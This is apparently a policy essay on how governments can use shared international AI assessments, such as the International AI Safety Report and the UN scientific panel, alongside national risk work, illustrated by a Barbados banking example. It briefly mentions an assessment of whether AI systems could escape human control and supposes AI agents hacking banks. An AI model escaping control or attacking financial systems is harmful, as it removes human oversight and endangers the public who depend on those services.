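Bengio and colleagues want to help governments with what they call the "evidence dilemma". A government that acts early may entrench rules that don't work, while one that waits for conclusive evidence may leave people unprotected. India accepts the second risk by mostly waiting for documented harm. The evidence dilemma closely resembles the Collingridge dilemma and is also the starting point of the Mila guide.

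Research summaries help with only part of this dilemma. They cover what existing studies show and how far to trust them, but people who work on foresight also have to consider events that nobody has yet been able to study.

The UN panel's treatment of jobs illustrates the difference. Like Finland's Committee for the Future, the panel notes that employment of young workers in occupations exposed to AI has fallen in the United States, while Danish data show almost no effect. It concludes that current research does not allow a clear conclusion. That is a sound scientific answer, but a finance minister may still have to decide this year whether to subsidise new call centres. A scenario writer would use the panel's findings to explore how the subsidy would turn out if the country followed the American pattern or the Danish one.

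The Safety Report includes scenarios from the OECD and forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute, but its evidence ages quickly. Bengio and colleagues used research published before December 2025, and wrote that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person half an hour. METR estimates that the length of software tasks AI can complete grows about sevenfold in a year. At that rate, the half-hour figure would be closer to three and a half hours by December 2026.

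The February edition also judged that current systems lacked the abilities needed to escape human control with no clear way for people to regain it. That may still be true, but an official who had read only that edition would not have known about the attack on Hugging Face or AISI's letter to the British prime minister.

*AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, October 2025) acknowledges that publishing the International AI Safety Report once a year is too slow, and introduces shorter "Key Updates". The second update came out six weeks later (PR Newswire, *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released*, 2025). No update seems to have followed the 2026 edition, although that year brought far more surprises.

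Even a perfectly current assessment would not resolve the dilemma. When the UN panel launched its report, UN Secretary-General António Guterres told governments "do not wait", according to UN News (2026). That was his own advice, because the panel's mandate does not allow it to recommend policy. A government that relies on the panel still needs someone at home who can judge which precautions are worth taking on weak evidence.

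### The climate panel as a model

Many people have wanted an AI equivalent of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which has summarised climate research for governments since 1988. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, called for one in 2023. Governments approve the IPCC's summaries line by line, which makes it awkward for them to reject the findings later.

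Tony Oweke represented 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, he argues that scientists on international assessment bodies must understand politics well enough for governments to use their work, but be free enough from politics for people to believe it. Work on climate and biodiversity shows that the right balance can lead to collective action, but bodies that fail to keep it lose their authority.

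The UN's AI panel has more freedom than the IPCC. The General Assembly appoints its members, but its reports don't need government approval, and members don't have to endorse every point. This helped the panel finish its first report in about three months, while the IPCC has completed six full assessments in more than thirty years. The IPCC's pace is tolerable because the climate changes slowly enough that a five-year-old assessment is still mostly right. It would be too slow for AI, where a five-year-old assessment would predate ChatGPT.

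Governments may find it easier to ignore a text they never approved. Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* (2026) reports that the General Assembly approved the panel by 117 votes to 2, with the United States, home to most of the leading AI companies, voting against. Two of the panel's 40 members are American, but they serve as individuals and cannot speak for the US government.

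The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI also has less access to facts than climate scientists do. Researchers can check temperature records independently, but AI companies hold much of the important data about their models. The panel complains that even government experts mostly receive the test results that developers choose to share, and it has no legal power to demand more.

The General Assembly limited the panel to non-military subjects. The panel's report therefore omits autonomous weapons, and a country worried about AI-guided drones needs another source.

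### What countries gain and lose by sharing

The financial case for sharing assessments is strong. If a hundred countries each spent £1 million on ten analysts to follow AI's capabilities, they would spend £100 million in total, and the analysts would read mostly the same papers. A joint team of a hundred analysts would cost each country £100,000. It could also include biologists or cryptographers whom few small countries could recruit on their own.

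Shared assessments also give countries a common set of facts. The British and Indian ministers responsible for AI both wrote forewords to the Safety Report, and the UN panel has members from China, Russia, India and Pakistan. Diplomats who accept the same description of what AI can do may still disagree about policy, but they can start from that description. Countries can also take part without spending much. Kenya, Rwanda and Chile, for example, each nominated someone to the Safety Report's advisory panel.

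Users of a shared assessment depend on the few countries that pay for it. Britain's AISI and Mila run the Safety Report's secretariat, while Germany, Japan, Spain and a private fund support the UN panel's secretariat. If a new British government lost interest, a hundred other governments could lose a source they had relied on, and most would have no say in the decision.

A more serious limitation is that writers abroad know little about any one country's exposure. Bengio and colleagues say that risks may take different forms in different places. According to the UN panel, most evidence on AI's effects comes from rich countries and English-language settings. One of its examples concerns Tigrinya, which seven to nine million people speak in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia. Translation software turned "You have been given intravenous antibiotics" into "You have been given intravenous insecticides".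 A hospital could not have predicted that mistake from a model's scores on English examinations.

International bodies can study AI capabilities while each country studies the consequences. The one exception is that countries also have to test how AI performs in their own languages. UNIN's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building* summarises the UN panel's advice that they can do this with questions written together with native speakers, which is much cheaper than testing whether a model can hack a power station.

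The UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, explained in Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026) that under the UN's latest proposal, countries would use a shared international framework to build their own safety institutions. UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for the framework on 23 November 2026, at the end of a summit in Bridgetown, Barbados. It would include common approaches to testing and independent evaluation of advanced models, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that he wants it within a year, along with more openness about serious incidents and near misses. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so somebody else will have to secure agreement on it.

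Countries have neglected their own part of the work more than the shared part. *UN Panel Urges Global South Countries to build AI Systems* (Boechat, 2026) reports that 83% of OECD members have a body responsible for governing AI in the public sector, but only 39% require a risk assessment before officials use a system. Poorer countries also lack people to respond when something goes wrong. Gill said high-income countries have 500 computer security incident response teams and low-income countries have six.

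### Barbados and its banks

In response to questions during the Bridgetown summit, Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, said an AI company should have to pay if one of its agents hacked a Barbadian bank. She also said her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off access to the company's models in an emergency, and wanted the switch to be a condition of sale.

Barbados can learn from shared sources how well AI agents hack, how fast they are improving, and how soon freely downloadable models may catch up. It cannot learn from them what an attack would do to Barbados. Suppose international evidence implied a 2% chance each year that hackers using AI would shut down a typical bank's payment system for several days. If Barbados had four main banks, the danger would depend on who ran those systems (all the figures are invented):

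| Chance in a year | Four separate systems | One shared supplier |
|---|---|---|
| At least one bank stops | 7.8% | 2% |
| All four stop at once | About 1 in 6 million | 2% |

A failure is more likely if the banks use separate systems, but people could still use another bank. If the banks share a supplier, a failure would stop wage payments, shops and hotels at the same time. The real situation is probably between the two columns, since one group of hackers might attack several banks. The international estimate is the same in both cases, so finding out which column is closer requires asking the banks about their suppliers. Foreign companies own most of the commercial banks in Barbados, so some answers might have to come from their owners in Toronto or Port of Spain.

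The same inquiries would show how useful a kill switch could be. It could help if an AI agent inside a Barbadian bank went wrong, but it would not stop a hacker using the model from another country. It might also shut down every public service that used the same model, so the government would need a list of those services before pressing the switch.

Barbados would still face the problem if it avoided frontier models. Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026) reports the UN panel's view that countries can avoid many AI risks by using narrower systems or adapted open models. This works for risks that come from a country's own use of AI, but attackers can use any model they choose.

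Two or three people at the central bank could do most of this work. They could also base a trigger on another country's tests. For example, if AISI reported that a freely downloadable model had broken into its hardened Zero Energy network, every bank might have three months to show that it could operate for a week without its main supplier. Because downloadable models follow closely behind the best closed ones, banks would be wise to start preparing before such a report.

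Barbados already divides the work in this way for hurricanes. The US National Hurricane Center in Miami forecasts each storm's path for the whole region, and Barbadian officials decide when to issue warnings and open shelters. But the centre updates its forecasts every six hours during a storm and publishes its past errors. The shared AI reports are updated less often and do not list past errors, so someone in the region has to follow AI developments between editions. Caribbean governments could together pay for a team of five to do this for the whole region, much as participants in Bridgetown proposed regional pools of computer chips. Each government would keep its own list of which banks and services would fail together.
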